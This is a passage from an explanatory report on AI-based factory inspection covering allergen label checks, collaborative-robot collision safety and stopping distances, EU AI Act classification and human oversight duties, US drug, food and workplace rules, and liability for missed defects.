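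Staff can test the system by sending through packs with the wrong allergen statement and confirming that the line rejects them. BRCGS, a food-safety standard that many retailers expect suppliers to meet, requires sites with automatic label checks to test the equipment at the start and end of each packing run, and at intervals that depend on how much food the site can trace and hold back. The test packs should include labels that differ from the right one by a single word, since a completely different design is easy to recognise.

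EU law requires food labels to emphasise any of 14 listed allergens among the ingredients, and US law requires them to declare any of nine. Recall notices for undeclared allergens rarely show which check failed, so they are weak evidence about inspection.

### Robots, lighting and haste at the station

When a robot moves the camera, as at the Silverline station, the main hazard is a collision with the operator. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work alongside people, describes two relevant ways to reduce this risk, the first of which is to limit how hard the robot can press or strike. The 2016 text sets limits by body part, such as 140 newtons for a trapped hand and 65 for the face. A robot's own force limit is not enough if it carries a sharp-edged lamp, because the edge concentrates the force.

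The second way is to stop the robot before it reaches a person. In simplified form, the distance required is

distance = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *s* + margin

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed, usually taken as 1.6 metres a second, and *v*ᵣ is the robot's. The system takes *t*ᵣ seconds to react, and the robot then takes *t*ₛ seconds and *s* metres to stop. The margin allows for an outstretched arm and measurement errors. With a robot moving at one metre a second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stop that takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres, the distance is 0.89 metres plus the margin. A camera system designed to find scratches is a poor choice for detecting people because a slower reaction increases this distance. With a reaction time of half a second, about as long as the Silverline AI takes to show a defect on the screen, the distance would be 1.93 metres plus the margin.

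*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* describes how Silverline's engineers protected workers with speed limits on the robot, marked zones for people and robots, compulsory training, and an emergency stop run by a separate safety controller. Planning software also reroutes or slows the robot when it detects an obstacle, and a monitoring program flags the AI's doubtful predictions before they become robot commands. These precautions are sensible, but the trial's performance measures did not include injuries or near misses.

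People need enough general light to see the robot and the edges of the work area, while the camera needs soft light without reflections. The engineers at Silverline had to adjust the lamps repeatedly to meet both needs. Dimming the room to improve the images could make the station more dangerous.

A backlog may tempt operators to reach into the robot's zone to free a stuck unit instead of stopping the machine. The review bench should be out of the robot's reach, and supervisors should have no way to raise the speed limit to clear a queue. Restarting should be quick, so that operators lose little time by stopping. Silverline's operators can start or stop the whole system with one button.

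### When inspection AI is high-risk under EU law

The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. An AI used in a product falls into this class if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is such a product itself, and if an outside body must assess that product before sale. These laws cover machinery, lifts, medical devices, vehicles and aircraft, among other things, but not medicines or food.

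The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, covers the most common case by providing that AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component. Examples include systems that look for scratches on cooker hoods or smudged print on shavers. But an AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever its maker intended it for.

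AI that looks for dangerous defects, such as cracks in brake discs, is hard to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list detecting worn safety-related parts as an example of a safety function and treat missed detections as a kind of failure. However, they also describe a safety component as part of the regulated product, whereas an inspection AI stays in the factory. Most such systems therefore probably fall outside the high-risk class, however serious the defects. This reading is uncertain because the Commission issued the draft before the July amendment.

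| System | Likely status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| AI that finds scratches or smudged print | Not high-risk |
| AI that finds cracks in brake discs at the factory | Probably not high-risk, but unsettled |
| AI that inspects vials or food labels | Not high-risk because of the medicine or food |
| Camera AI that stops a robot when a person comes near | High-risk if the machine or component requires outside assessment |
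| AI that evaluates individual inspectors' performance | Generally high-risk |

The Act separately lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers (last row). A factory can count how many seeded defects an operator finds without using AI. But software that uses AI to rate inspectors from their eye movements or overrides could be high-risk, even though the defect detector on the same line is not.

### Human oversight and the dates that apply

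Article 14 of the AI Act sets out the human oversight that a high-risk system must allow, and the July amendment left it unchanged. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. If an inspection AI were high-risk, having operators review only the units it flags might not satisfy this article, because an operator who never sees the passed units cannot reverse a wrong pass.

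Since the July amendment, these requirements no longer apply directly under the AI Act to AI that protects people from machines. The Commission must instead write equivalent ones into the EU Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the change is meant to spare manufacturers two separate assessments, but that its effect depends on the Commission's final wording. The provisions the Commission must carry over include Article 14 but not Article 26, which covers the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI. A factory's duties towards people working near the robot will therefore still come mainly from workplace safety law.

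| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amended AI Act, including a duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as evaluating workers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, and the new AI requirements for machinery |

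As of December 2026, neither set of high-risk rules applies yet, and the 2006 directive still governs new machinery. The duty to support staff's understanding of AI already applies to ordinary inspection AI. Both the supplier and the factory must take measures suited to the staff's knowledge and work, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

### The main US rules

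The main US rules for these cases cover the product or the workplace and apply whether or not the factory uses AI. Drug manufacturers may use automatic equipment, but they must check it routinely under a written programme and keep records. Their quality control unit has the authority to approve or reject the product. In April 2026, the Food and Drug Administration included a separate subsection on inappropriate use of AI in a warning letter about drug manufacturing, according to Scilife. Manufacturers therefore cannot assume that the agency will wait for AI-specific rules before it acts.

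Food manufacturers that identify allergens as a hazard needing control must have written procedures to ensure that labels on finished food list them. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards, and federal rules require guards on dangerous machinery. A factory that buys a collaborative robot still has to assess the whole station, including the camera, the lamps and the product.

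### Who is responsible for a mistake

| | Product safety | Worker safety |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the inspection system | Meets its contract and, for high-risk AI, supplies instructions, test results and means of oversight | Supplies a safe machine with the required assessment and instructions |
| Factory | Proves that the AI works on its own products, controls their release and acts on reports of harm | Assesses the station's risks, trains staff and keeps safeguards working |
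| Operator | Follows the procedure, records verdicts truthfully and reports doubts | Uses the safeguards and reports hazards |

An injured customer can usually claim against the product's manufacturer, even if the AI passed the defective unit. EU law makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even if nobody proves negligence. A new directive, covering products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. But an inspection AI that stays in the factory is not a component of the products it inspects, so the factory would probably have to recover any money from the AI's supplier under their contract.

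EU law requires operators to take reasonable care and use safety devices correctly, but the employer remains responsible. The same principle should apply to product safety. If a factory knows that its operators wrongly dismiss one in ten genuine flags and still lets a single operator release a dangerous unit, its procedure will predictably let such units through, and disciplining the operator will not prevent the next case.
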